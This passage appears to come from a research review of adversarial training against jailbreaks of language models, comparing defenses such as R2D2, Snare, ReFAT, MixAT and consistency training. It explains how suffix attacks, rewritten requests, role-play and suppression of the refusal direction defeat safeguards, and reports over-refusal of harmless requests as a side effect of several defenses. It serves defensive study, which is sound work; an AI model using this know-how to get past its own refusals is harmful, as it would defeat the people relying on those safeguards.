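The suffixes may also have made R2D2 produce nonsense, which the judge would count as a failed attack. Asking the model harmless questions followed by GCG suffixes would show whether it refuses them, answers normally or produces nonsense. The paper's usefulness test, MT-Bench, uses ordinary questions and doesn't measure over-refusal. R2D2 scored 6.0 on it, compared with 6.5 for a chat version of Mistral 7B.

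### Short training suffixes against long attacks

Longer suffixes give an attacker more freedom, but training on them takes more time and memory. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) argues that the length of the training suffixes needs to grow only with the square root of the length of the attack suffixes.

They prove a version of this for a system much simpler than a chat model, a one-layer transformer with linear attention that solves regression problems. Its prompt contains *N* examples, each with an input *x* of *d* numbers and a label *y* = *w* · *x*, followed by a new input whose label it must predict. The attacker adds *M* more examples and can shift each of their inputs by a distance of up to ε. Training aims to minimize the squared error under the worst shifts,

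$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert \delta_i \rVert \le \epsilon} \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\hat{y}_\theta - y\big)^2\Big].$$

This is a true min-max problem, although the proof replaces the error with an upper bound that is easier to minimize. If the model trains with *M*<sub>train</sub> added examples and then faces *M*<sub>test</sub>, its worst-case error is at most

$$O(d) + O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{N}\right) + O\!\left(N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}\right),$$

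where *O* hides constant factors. The proof assumes that neither suffix length exceeds a fixed multiple of *N*, that ε grows in proportion to √*d*, and that the spread of the inputs is bounded. It also assumes that training continues indefinitely from a particular kind of starting point.

Only the last term depends on the suffix lengths, and it stays the same as long as √*M*<sub>test</sub>/*M*<sub>train</sub> stays the same. For example, with a training length of 10 and an attack length of 20, the fraction in that term is 400/10,000, or 0.04. If the attack length quadruples to 80, doubling the training length to 20 keeps the fraction at 0.04 (6,400/160,000).

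The theorem doesn't show that short suffixes are as good as long ones. Against the attack of length 80, training on suffixes of length 40 instead of 20 would make the last term 16 times smaller. The theorem also gives only an upper limit on the error, and nothing in the regression problem corresponds to a refusal or an answer format.

Fu and colleagues then trained five chat models with GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens and attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. When the attack was also GCG, the correlation between ASR and √*M*<sub>test</sub>/*M*<sub>train</sub> was above 0.7 in every model. This is consistent with the theorem but doesn't establish the square-root relationship, because a positive correlation could also appear if the required training length grew in direct proportion to the attack length. The 48 results for each model come from only six trained versions, so they are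 not independent and the reported p-values are probably too small.

Whatever the exact relationship, training with 20-token suffixes reduced the success rate of suffix attacks by at least 30% in every setting, even for attacks of 120 tokens. This training took 12 to 14 hours, about a third less than training with 50-token suffixes.

The protection carried over unevenly to attacks other than GCG. Two other suffix attacks nearly stopped working in most cases, while the results for two more varied by model. The table shows the ASR of two attacks that don't use suffixes. DeepInception hides the request in nested fictional scenes.

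| Attack and model | No adversarial training | 20-token suffixes | 50-token suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Vicuna | 84% | 42% | 55% |
| PAIR, Qwen2.5 | 71% | 25% | 26% |
| DeepInception, Vicuna | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepInception, Qwen2.5 | 89% | 0% | 0% |

PAIR's ASR fell much more here than with R2D2, so poor transfer to rewritten requests isn't inevitable. But longer training suffixes gave no further protection against PAIR, so the gain may come mainly from the refusals. As with R2D2, these comparisons don't separate the effect of the refusals from that of the suffixes.

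The training also made ordinary answers worse. The models still had win rates near or above 50% against Davinci003, an OpenAI model from 2022, but that is a low standard.

### New requests, new suffixes and new positions

A model trained on adversarial suffixes may resist a new attack only because the attack resembles those used in training, so it matters how the new attack differs from them. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* helps identify which differences matter. The researchers made 100 GCG suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on four chat models, then tried every suffix on all the other requests.

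They measured how far a suffix moves the model's state away from refusal. If *v* is the refusal direction, *a* is the model's state for the request alone and *a*ₛ is its state with the suffix added, this "suffix push" is

$$\Delta = \langle a, v\rangle - \langle a_s, v\rangle.$$

The push was the strongest predictor of success on other requests in three of the four models. In Vicuna, a better predictor was how strongly the request alone activated the refusal direction. Similarity in meaning between the original and new requests explained less than 5% of the variation in every model. The transferability study therefore suggests that changing the request is a fairly mild test, because a suffix can have much the same effect on very different requests.

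An attack can also be new in where it places the optimized string. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) optimized GCG strings to go before or after 100 harmful requests on five chat models, then tried each string at the other end. When they attacked the same model they had used to optimize the strings, moving a suffix to the front helped little. Counting an attack as successful if it worked in either position raised the ASR by six points on Vicuna and by at most one on the other models.

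Moving a suffix in front of the request mattered much more when the suffix came from another model. Suffixes from Llama 2 made Vicuna comply with 24% of the requests when placed after the request, and 73% when success in either position counted. Some of that increase may come from having two attempts. But on Llama 2, successful prefixes received less attention than the request in most layers, while suffixes received more attention in the later layers, so the string may defeat refusal in different ways depending on its position.

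Neither study included a suffix-trained model. The table shows which kinds of new attack R2D2 and the models trained by Fu and colleagues have been tested against.

| What is new about the attack | R2D2 | Models trained by Fu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A new GCG suffix | 5.5% ASR | Much lower ASR than before training |
| A suffix longer than those in training | No result | Lower ASR, at up to 120 tokens |
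| A different search for token strings | 0% to 5.5% ASR | Near zero for two attacks, mixed for two |
| A rewritten request (PAIR) | 48% ASR | 42% on Vicuna, 25% on Qwen2.5 |
| A suffix moved to the front | No result | No result |
| A suffix fitted to harmless data | No result | No result |

The PAIR figures in the last column are for 20-token training suffixes. Testers could also use generators such as *SALSA* (Rajput and colleagues, 2026), which learns from existing suffixes and can quickly produce more varied ones.

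Measuring how GCG suffixes shift the model's state could also help explain how R2D2 works. If the suffixes no longer move the state away from refusal, the training has blocked the usual mechanism. If they move it toward refusal, even after harmless questions, the model is probably treating gibberish as a signal to refuse.

### Snare and its trap tokens

Another approach lets the attacker search but tries to control where the search ends. *Snare* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) chooses 100 rare "trap tokens" and trains a model so that searches tend to run into them. The provider can then look for these tokens in incoming prompts. Training uses random suffixes instead of optimized ones, so it needs no compute-intensive inner search.

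For each random suffix *s*, Snare makes a copy *s′* in which a trap token replaces one of the tokens. Let *L*(*s*) be the attacker's loss, the negative log-probability of a harmful answer after the suffix. Two of the four terms that training minimizes are

$$\max\big(0,\ L(s') - L(s) + \gamma\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \max\big(0,\ \eta - L(s')\big).$$

The first term makes the trap version look better to the attacker than the ordinary version, by a margin γ. The second keeps the attacker's loss above a floor η, so that a trap is unlikely to produce a harmful answer. The third makes a gradient search rank trap tokens as the best swaps. The fourth favors a fixed harmless answer after a trap, because some attacks stop as soon as the model no longer refuses.

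Du and colleagues tested five suffix attacks on three models with 100 harmful requests. The defense lowered the average attack success rate from 53% to 1%, but the 1% excludes successful attacks whose suffixes could be traced. The rate is 8.3% when those are counted.

| Attack | Successes in 300 attempts | Traced |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 9 | 4 |
| AutoDAN | 4 | 3 |
| Probe (a faster version of GCG) | 5 | 1 |
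| Transfer (suffixes designed to work across models) | 91 | 91 |
| JSAA (a random search) | 15 | 10 |

The paper reports that Snare traced 87.9% of successful jailbreaks, but 91 of the 109 it traced came from the Transfer attack. Without that attack, it traced 18 of 33, or 55%. Tracing also raised false alarms on 0.2% of harmless texts for two of the models and 5% for Vicuna.

The traps don't seem to be the main reason the attacks fail. On Qwen2.5, only 20% of GCG's final prompts contained a trap token, yet none succeeded. GCG still failed when the attacker knew all the trap tokens, avoided them and searched for 4,000 steps. Removing any one of the four terms also left the ASR at 1% or less. One possible reason is that training can satisfy the first term by raising *L*(*s*), which makes harmful answers less likely after ordinary suffixes too.

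*Snare* also tests a model trained on refusals of the same requests without traps, a comparison missing from the R2D2 experiment. Under AutoDAN, this training reduced the ASR from 29% to 14% on Llama 3 and from 49% to 20% on Vicuna, but did not help on Qwen2.5. Refusals alone can therefore explain part of the gain from this kind of training on some models. Snare did much better, with only four successful attacks in 300 attempts, but AutoDAN is an easy attack for it to defend against. AutoDAN counts any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, so it stops too early when Snare gives a harmless answer. An attacker who checked the answers could keep searching.

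The results on transfer are mixed. Du and colleagues report that suffixes from undefended models had an ASR of zero on the Snare versions, probably because their ASR excludes traced successes such as the 91 in the table. They also tested suffixes optimized against Snare models on other open models. Snare reduced the average success of suffixes from Llama 3 by 61.4%, but did not consistently reduce it for suffixes from Qwen2.5 or Vicuna. An attacker might therefore still use a Snare model to find suffixes that work on other companies' models.

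Snare also helped against attacks that don't use optimized suffixes. The average ASR fell from 38% to 4% for handwritten jailbreaks and from 17% to 6% for PAIR. But PAIR was a weak attack here even without a defense, and on Qwen2.5 its ASR fell only from 14% to 10%. Accuracy on general knowledge questions dropped by 0.7 to 4.2 points, and the usefulness tests didn't measure over-refusal.

### The feature behind a suffix

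Training on a suffix could affect the feature behind it in several ways. With the numbered-list suffix that Zhao and colleagues fitted to harmless data, for example, the model might stop writing lists when it sees the suffix, keep writing them but refuse harmful requests, or refuse anything that ends in gibberish. Only the second outcome fixes the weakness without losing a format that users want.

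R2D2's results suggest the last outcome, at least in part. If so, the model might refuse harmful requests with the list suffix only because the suffix looks strange. The list format could still override refusal when a user asks for a numbered list in ordinary words, or after someone has fine-tuned the model on lists.

One term in R2D2's loss lowers the probability of the agreeing openings that GCG aims for, but the list suffix leads to answers that begin with "1." The other term makes refusals more likely, which could still protect the model, but only if the effect carries over from GCG's suffixes to the list suffix.

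None of the works cited here trained a model on suffixes fitted to harmless data, or attacked a suffix-trained model with one. A useful experiment would train a model on harmful and harmless requests that all include the list suffix, pairing the harmful ones with refusals and the harmless ones with numbered lists. The model would then have to use the request, not the suffix, to decide whether to refuse. Afterward, the researchers could fit a new suffix to the same lists and also ask for lists in plain words. If the model refused harmful requests in both tests and still wrote lists for harmless ones, the training would have changed how the format interacts with refusal. If only the original suffix had stopped working, the training would have removed only one way to trigger the format.

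## Adversarial training on internal states and mixed attacks

R2D2 trains a model to refuse requests that carry optimized suffixes, but in *HarmBench* it gave much less protection against attacks that reword the request. Training on particular strings may be too narrow. If many attacks make the same change inside a model, a developer could train the model to refuse despite that change, and the protection should carry over to attacks that look different.

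### Changing vectors instead of tokens

The first methods that trained on altered internal states aimed largely to save compute. In 2024, Xhonneux and colleagues introduced continuous adversarial training (CAT), which alters the vectors that represent the tokens of a harmful request. In the same year, Sheshadri and colleagues used latent adversarial training (LAT), which alters activations deeper in the model. If *h* is the activations, δ the change, *r* a refusal and *c* a harmful answer, LAT looks for weights θ that solve

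$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon}\ \log p_\theta(c \mid h+\delta) - \log p_\theta(r \mid h+\delta)\Big].$$

Latent adversarial training (LAT) pits the model against an attacker, as suffix training does, but the attacker changes activations instead of tokens, which makes the search much shorter. The version of LAT in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) takes 16 search steps. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even an eight-step search accounts for about two-thirds of LAT's compute.

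Most altered vectors don't correspond to any text, so a model may learn to resist changes that no prompt could cause while remaining vulnerable to some that prompts do cause.

### A change that several attacks share

Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, studied Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B to find a change that real attacks have in common. They computed each model's refusal direction at every layer by taking the average activation for 500 harmful requests at the last token of the user's message and subtracting the average for 500 harmless ones.

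They then ran GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and a set of handwritten jailbreaks on 400 harmful requests. In the successful attempts, all four attacks shifted the average activation away from refusal, and the shift matched that direction much more closely than it matched a random one. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) found the same with six attacks, which reduced activity along the refusal direction by up to 83%.

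Yu and colleagues also reset activity along the refusal direction to its usual level for harmful requests while the model was under attack, and the attacks then mostly failed. This shows that restoring the activity is usually enough to stop these attacks. It doesn't show that they succeed only by suppressing it, because adding the refusal direction can make a model refuse even harmless requests, so the reset might also block an attack that works in some other way.

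### Refusal feature adversarial training

Yu and colleagues' method, refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT), removes the refusal direction during training and requires the model to refuse all the same. If *r̂* is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, the method replaces each activation *h* with

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat r)\,\hat r.$$

For example, if *h* is (3, 4) and *r̂* is (1, 0), then *h′* is (0, 4). The model can no longer use the first number to recognize a harmful request, so it has to learn to use the second.

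Training minimizes

$$-\,p\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(r \mid x, H')\big] - (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(r \mid x, H)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid u)\big].$$

Here *x* is a harmful request, *r* its refusal, and *H* and *H′* the activations with and without the refusal direction. The last term keeps the model useful by training it on helpful answers *y* to harmless requests *u*. With *p* at 0.5, the method removes the direction for about half of the harmful examples. It removes it in the last 50% to 75% of the layers, and only during training.

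The refusal direction moves as the weights change, so ReFAT re-estimates it every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. This estimate replaces the inner search. Yu and colleagues argue that removing the direction comes close to the worst possible change, because it affected the model's preference for refusing more than most of 99 random directions did. That is a weak test, since activations have thousands of dimensions and a random direction is unlikely to be near the worst one.

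The table gives ASRs averaged over three automated judges. "Refusals only" means training on the same data without removing the direction. In the last column, the attacker removes the direction from the finished model.

| Model and training | No attack | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Handwritten | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, original | 10.4% | 27.1% | 29.9% | 2.1% | 7.1% | 53.3% |
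| Llama 3, refusals only | 4.9% | 28.3% | 29.1% | 1.5% | 7.2% | 50.8% |
| Llama 3, R2D2 | 4.8% | 22.5% | 19.4% | 1.3% | 6.3% | 43.9% |
| Llama 3, ReFAT | 7.6% | 13.3% | 11.5% | 0.9% | 5.5% | 10.4% |
| Mistral, original | 41.1% | 63.5% | 69.7% | 77.4% | 72.9% | 85.6% |
| Mistral, refusals only | 13.5% | 57.5% | 43.4% | 50.1% | 15.3% | 70.0% |
| Mistral, R2D2 | 5.6% | 22.7% | 39.5% | 27.4% | 19.2% | 44.6% |
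| Mistral, ReFAT | 5.8% | 16.6% | 21.8% | 28.5% | 6.5% | 21.1% |
| Gemma, original | 28.7% | 61.4% | 38.4% | 13.0% | 26.2% | 92.8% |
| Gemma, refusals only | 5.1% | 54.7% | 29.5% | 11.8% | 9.9% | 44.2% |
| Gemma, ReFAT | 5.2% | 11.6% | 8.8% | 6.5% | 9.9% | 18.8% |

The refusals-only rows provide a comparison that *HarmBench* lacked. Training on refusals alone hardly helped against GCG, so most of ReFAT's protection there must come from removing the direction. The protection also extended to PAIR's rewritten requests. This is the best evidence for training against a shared internal change, because ReFAT never trains on jailbreak prompts.

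But transfer was uneven. AutoDAN still succeeded 28.5% of the time on Mistral, and on Gemma ReFAT did no better than refusals alone against handwritten jailbreaks. On Llama 3, CAT and LAT did slightly better than ReFAT against GCG (11.8% and 9.1% attack success) but worse against PAIR (16.1% and 20.7%). The low rates in the last column are less surprising, because ReFAT trains on nearly the same change.

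ReFAT takes far less compute than R2D2. Each ReFAT training step needs an average of 1.5 forward passes, which compute the model's output, and one backward pass, which computes gradients. R2D2 needs 2,566 forward passes and 6 backward passes, while CAT and LAT need 11 of each. The ReFAT paper reports that R2D2 takes 1,700 times as much compute as ReFAT, but that ratio counts only forward passes. The ratio is about 1,030 when both kinds are counted.

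The training also seems to reduce usefulness only slightly. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 0.7 points for Llama 3 and Mistral and rose by 0.4 for Gemma. On XSTest's harmless but dangerous-sounding requests, compliance stayed about the same for Llama 3 and Gemma and fell from 92.4% to 88.4% for Mistral. However, the training data included 150 XSTest examples, so this kind of request was not new to the models.

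Yu and colleagues found that some GCG prompts still worked against ReFAT by pushing the model into Italian or slang. They had estimated the refusal direction from ordinary English instructions, and they suggest using more varied ones. Coalson and Hong left ReFAT out of their comparison because it had no official code and they couldn't reliably reproduce the published figures.

### MixAT's paraphrases and perturbations

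*MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) combines changes to a request's wording with changes to its token vectors. The method starts with a paraphrase from PAP, a known attack that rewords requests using one of 40 persuasion strategies. It then searches for a small change to the paraphrase's token vectors, as CAT does for plain requests. Half of the training batches use paraphrases and half use plain requests.

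They also measure success more strictly. If *A* is a set of attacks, *D* a set of requests, and *I*ₐ(*d*) is 1 when attack *a* succeeds on request *d*, the "at least one" rate is

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D}\ \max_{a \in A} I_a(d).$$

Suppose each of five attacks works on two of ten requests, and no two attacks work on the same one. The average ASR is 20%, but the at-least-one rate is 100%. The at-least-one rate better describes the danger from someone who can try several attacks and needs only one to work. It is never lower than the ASR of the best single attack. It also tends to rise as researchers add attacks, partly because each one gives the judge another chance to wrongly flag a response as harmful, so rates from different sets of attacks aren't comparable.

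The table shows results for Zephyr 7B on 40 harmful requests. The average covers plain requests and six attacks, and the last column is the share of harmless XSTest requests that the model answered.

| Training | PAP | GCG | Average | At least one | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 85.0% | 90.0% | 100% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 | 65.0% | 0.0% | 21.1% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| CAT | 40.0% | 5.0% | 20.0% | 70.0% | 50.8% |
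| Paraphrases only | 2.5% | 55.0% | 22.1% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| MixAT | 0.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| MixAT with some GCG suffixes | 0.0% | 2.5% | 2.1% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

R2D2, CAT and training on paraphrases did respectably on average, but each left at least 70% of the requests open to at least one attack. CAT did well against GCG but not against paraphrases, and training on paraphrases had the opposite result. MixAT did well against both. Alternating between paraphrases and altered vectors was less effective than MixAT, with an at-least-one rate of 22.5%, so altering the vectors of the paraphrase itself seems to help.

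With 40 requests, each success changes the rate by 2.5 percentage points, and the attacks are random. In three rounds of attacks on the same CAT model, at least one attack succeeded on 70%, 40% and 55% of requests. MixAT's rates ranged from 12.5% to 17.5%, so its lead is too large to be chance, but the order of the weaker defenses is uncertain. The rates also depend on the choice of requests. PAIR succeeded against R2D2 on 7.5% of the 40 requests from HarmBench and on 87.5% of 40 harmful ones from XSTest.

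MixAT also worked on larger models, but it made them refuse many more harmless requests. The at-least-one rate fell from 100% to 15% for Qwen2.5-14B and to 7.5% for Qwen2.5-32B, while compliance with harmless XSTest requests fell from about 99% to 40.4% and 47.2%, respectively. Llama 3's score on MT-Bench dropped from 73.3 to 55.6 out of 100. MMLU alone does not show most of these side effects, since it fell by at most 2.1 points in any of the four main models.

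Some of this over-refusal may come from the training data rather than from adversarial training itself. Llama 3 8B trained with CAT answered 96.6% of harmless XSTest requests in Yu and colleagues' experiment, 48.4% in the MixAT experiment and 18% in Coalson and Hong's. Only Yu and colleagues included XSTest examples in the training data. The three studies used different judges and subsets of XSTest, but a gap this large suggests that developers should train on harmless requests that sound dangerous. They should then test for over-refusal on requests from another source.

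MixAT is also fairly cheap to train. Dékány and colleagues estimate a cost of about $11 for Zephyr, compared with $20 for CAT and $192 for R2D2. Adding GCG suffixes to a tenth of the training examples raised MixAT's cost to about $80.

### Attacks that training did not anticipate

A defense trained on a mix of known attacks can still fail against new ones. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (2025) proposes that new jailbreaks mostly recombine techniques from older ones. It trains a model on combinations of recurring techniques, tests it on attacks that appeared later, and reports better resistance with little over-refusal. Splitting attacks by date is a realistic test, because a developer can't train on attacks that don't exist yet. But the defense still depends on future attacks using familiar techniques.

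*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, February 2026) tested CAT, LAT and MixAT with an attack that none of them had trained on. The attack, inpainting, uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in any missing part of a text. Given the start of a harmful answer, the model writes prompts that could plausibly have led to it. The table gives results on 100 harmful requests. "Any attack" is the share of requests for which at least one of five attacks succeeded, including repeated plain requests.

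| Model and training | GCG | PAIR | Inpainting | Any attack | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, none | 39% | 30% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, CAT | 4% | 13% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, LAT | 9% | 15% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, MixAT with GCG | 4% | 3% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, DAT | 8% | 8% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, none | 92% | 45% | 99% | 100% | 74.8% |
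| Qwen2.5-14B, CAT | 9% | 14% | 92% | 93% | 54.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MixAT with GCG | 5% | 2% | 75% | 75% | 38.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DAT | 5% | 0% | 14% | 18% | 46.4% |

The older defenses still worked against GCG and PAIR but mostly failed against inpainting, so training on altered internal states did not give general protection. For MixAT with GCG on Qwen2.5-14B, the share of requests for which at least one attack succeeded was 5% in the original paper and 75% in this evaluation. The difference was mainly due to one additional attack.

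DAT, Hu and colleagues' own method, applies CAT to prompts from the diffusion model. Its low inpainting rates are not evidence of transfer, since it trains on the same kind of prompt. When Llama 3 was trained on these prompts without the altered vectors, its inpainting ASR was 23%, but an attack that tries many random variations of a prompt succeeded 88% of the time. With altered vectors, that attack never succeeded. As with MixAT, varied prompts and altered vectors protected against different attacks.

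### Different attacks, different features

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (BlackboxNLP workshop), Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) question whether attacks share one mechanism. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests on five open models, then trained probes to predict, from the model's internal state at the prompt's last token, whether an attack would succeed. Some probes were linear, and others were small neural networks, which can also detect non-linear patterns.

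The probes were at least 70% accurate on methods they had trained on, and over 80% accurate for three of the models. The researchers then held out each of the ten most successful methods in turn. Average accuracy on the held-out methods was 41% to 64% in four models, compared with about 50% for random guessing. It was 74% to 79% in Ministral, which had no specific safety training. The researchers conclude that different methods exploit different features of the prompt.

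Poor transfer does not by itself show that jailbreak methods work differently inside the model. Some methods succeed far more often than others, so a probe could predict success by detecting which method was used. It would then fail on a new method even if all the methods worked the same way. Non-linear probes also transferred no better than linear ones overall.

To test for causes, Kirch and colleagues used the probes to change the models' internal states. The unmodified models answered an average of 21.0% of 100 plain harmful requests. Changes based on a simple non-linear network raised this to 41.0% or lowered it to 4.8%, depending on their direction, while linear changes moved it only to 27.8% or 15.2%. This suggests that features that a single linear direction doesn't capture affect refusal. However, the changes based on the network could differ for each activation, and another non-linear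 probe raised compliance less than the linear one did. Kirch and colleagues also acknowledge that there may be universal features their probes couldn't find.

These results can be consistent with Yu and colleagues' finding if several attacks suppress the refusal direction but also make other changes that determine whether they work. Even if the shift an attack causes has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the refusal direction, three-quarters of the shift's squared length lies in other directions. A defense built on one direction should therefore help against many attacks but stop few of them completely, which is roughly what ReFAT's results show.

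### Beyond one refusal direction

Coalson and Hong try to give a model several independent ways to refuse. They find a refusal direction, remove it and train the model to refuse without it. They then find another direction, remove both and train again, repeating the process for ten rounds in total. The table shows their results averaged over six attacks and five models. DeepRefusal, which closely resembles ReFAT, removes a single direction at random layers and positions.

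| Training | Average ASR | XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4% | 92.4% |
| CAT | 4.5% | 46.4% |
| LAT | 2.1% | 61.2% |
| DeepRefusal | 3.3% | 59.6% |
| Several directions | 1.6% | 79.6% |

Removing several directions did better than removing one, but it beat LAT by a margin small enough to be chance. The XSTest comparison favors the new method because Coalson and Hong trained it on 200 XSTest requests and tested it on 50 others. One attack, which reverses word order, still succeeded 21.5% of the time on Gemma 2 9B.

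Their measurements on Llama 3 support the view that different attacks share some mechanisms but not all. AutoDAN and PAIR suppressed the first two directions by 53% to 58% and the next three by 25% to 45%, while GCG suppressed all five by only 10% to 15%. Removing all ten directions from the trained model raised its ASR on plain harmful requests only from 0% to 1%. The last five directions were hardly active on any prompt, so the model may have learned to refuse partly through non-linear features.

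Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, argue that defenses such as ReFAT protect only against the estimate of the refusal direction used in training, and that an attacker with the model's weights can make a new estimate afterward from other prompts, layers or token positions. Their method instead trains the model so that harmful and harmless requests overlap along the refusal direction while it still refuses the harmful ones. It had the best average score across eight models in a comparison with six other defenses, including ReFAT and LAT. The comparison covers changes to the weights and forced openings, so it doesn't show which method best resists suffixes.

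All the 2026 comparisons here used open models with at most 14 billion parameters, which are much weaker than the strongest current systems. None of the studies tested a suffix fitted to harmless data, such as Zhao and colleagues' numbered-list suffix. ReFAT should help if that suffix suppresses the refusal direction. It might also help if the suffix prevents refusal by making the answer open with a list. When Yu and colleagues removed the refusal direction from a ReFAT-trained Llama 3, the sample answers in their paper opened in a friendly tone and then refused. A model that can refuse after such an opening might also be able to refuse after "1." This would be easy to test with the existing list suffix.

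## Training models to ignore irrelevant parts of a prompt

Refusal feature adversarial training teaches a model to refuse even after its activations are changed in a particular way. Consistency training changes the prompt instead. The developer takes a request that the model handles well, adds something that shouldn't affect the answer, and trains the model to respond as it did to the original request. If this taught the model to ignore irrelevant features in general, it could also stop a list format from overriding the model's refusal.

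### Matching outputs and matching activations

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of training models to ignore irrelevant parts of a prompt. Both use pairs of prompts, a plain one *p* and an altered one *p′*. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), from earlier work, trains the model to match its outputs across each pair. Activation consistency training (ACT), introduced in the paper, trains it to match its internal activations.

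One of the prompt pairs concerns sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. The plain prompt asks what 2 + 2 is and offers the options (A) 4 and (B) 5. The altered prompt first adds that a math expert usually answers (B).

For BCT, the original model answers the plain prompt, say with "(A)". That answer *y* becomes the target for the altered prompt, and training minimizes

$$L_{\text{BCT}} = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid p', y_{<t}).$$

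If the hint cuts the probability of "(A)" to 0.25, the loss is 1.39. Raising the probability to 0.9 lowers the loss to 0.11. In a jailbreak pair, the plain prompt is a harmful request, and the altered prompt puts the same request inside, for example, a role-play. The target is the model's own refusal.

ACT doesn't use an answer at all. It records the original model's activations on the plain prompt and trains the model to produce the same activations on the altered one:

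$$L_{\text{ACT}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,l}\Big[\big\lVert h_{\theta,t,l}(p') - h_{\theta_0,t,l}(p)\big\rVert^2\Big],$$

where *t* is a token, *l* a layer and θ₀ the original weights. Suppose the activation at one token and layer is (1, 2) for the plain question and (3, 1) after the hint. The squared distance is 4 + 1 = 5, and training moves the second vector toward the first. Training on every token made the model behave erratically, so ACT uses only the ending that the two prompts share. In the arithmetic pair, that is the whole question.

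Before any training, Irpan and colleagues copied the plain prompt's activations into Gemma 2 2B while it processed the altered prompt. This raised the rate at which the model resisted the wrong suggestion from 49% to 86%. Training should therefore work if it can make the model produce matching activations on its own.

### Fewer jailbreaks and more refusals

For the jailbreak experiments, the researchers altered harmful requests from HarmBench by adding role-play, putting adversarial text before or after the request, or hiding the request in a long list of harmless ones. They kept only pairs in which the model refused the plain request and answered the altered one, which left 830 to 1,330 pairs per model. The table shows each model's ASR on ClearHarm, another set of harmful requests, with jailbreaks applied, and the share of 105 harmless but suspicious-looking WildJailbreak prompts it answered.

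| Model | ASR, untrained | ASR, ACT | ASR, BCT | Harmless answered, untrained | Harmless answered, ACT | Harmless answered, BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.4% | 16.9% | 2.1% | 95.2% | 93.3% | 92.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.3% | 13.5% | 3.5% | 93.3% | 95.2% | 90.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88.8% | 72.4% | 33.7% | 98.1% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 56.3% | 11.0% | 97.1% | 100% | 89.4% |
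| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8% | 52.2% | 2.9% | 98.1% | 95.2% | 73.1% |

BCT blocked far more jailbreaks than ACT on every model. But after BCT, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about a quarter of the harmless prompts, and its answer rate on XSTest fell from 89.5% to 77.9%. ACT lowered the XSTest rate to 81.4%, a drop of only seven prompts out of 86, which could be chance. The training data lacked the harmless examples that developers normally add to prevent over-refusal. Some other BCT settings reduced helpfulness less but also improved safety less.

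Training on an older model's responses also reduced jailbreaks, which makes it less clear that consistency is what helped. When the researchers trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on the same jailbreak prompts but with Gemini 2.0 Flash's responses as targets, the ASR fell to 11.2% and the model still answered 87.5% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts. On Gemma 3 4B, the older model's responses cut the ASR to 3.9%, much further than BCT did. Much of BCT's benefit may therefore come from pairing jailbreak prompts with refusals, which is a form of adversarial training.

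### Why output matching blocked more jailbreaks

Irpan and colleagues speculate that ACT creates a cautious detector of unsafe prompts, which seldom flags harmless prompts but misses many harmful ones. This mostly describes the results, and a more concrete explanation is that the methods apply their losses in different places.

In a chat model, the activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. Text added before a request therefore changes the activations throughout the request, and ACT can correct all of them. When the text comes after the request, the request's activations don't change. The prompts with and without the added text then have only the chat template's closing markers in common after that point, so ACT can train on just those few tokens. BCT trains on the whole answer wherever the added text is, and directly makes a refusal more likely. The researchers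 acknowledge that ACT is weaker against jailbreaks with text at the end, though it still reduced their success.

Training Gemini 2.5 Flash with both the BCT and ACT losses was no better than using BCT alone, perhaps because the ACT loss had too little weight to matter. The average attack success rate was 6.6% with both losses and 5.7% with BCT alone.

However, ACT can work even when applied at only a few tokens. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) applied it at about six template tokens in five reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. They trained on about 100 pairs of harmful requests and jailbreak rewrites, plus 100 harmless prompts. They also trained a separate attacker model against each defended model. The attacker succeeded nearly every time against undefended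 models and almost never against three of the ACT-trained ones. BCT gave less reliable protection.

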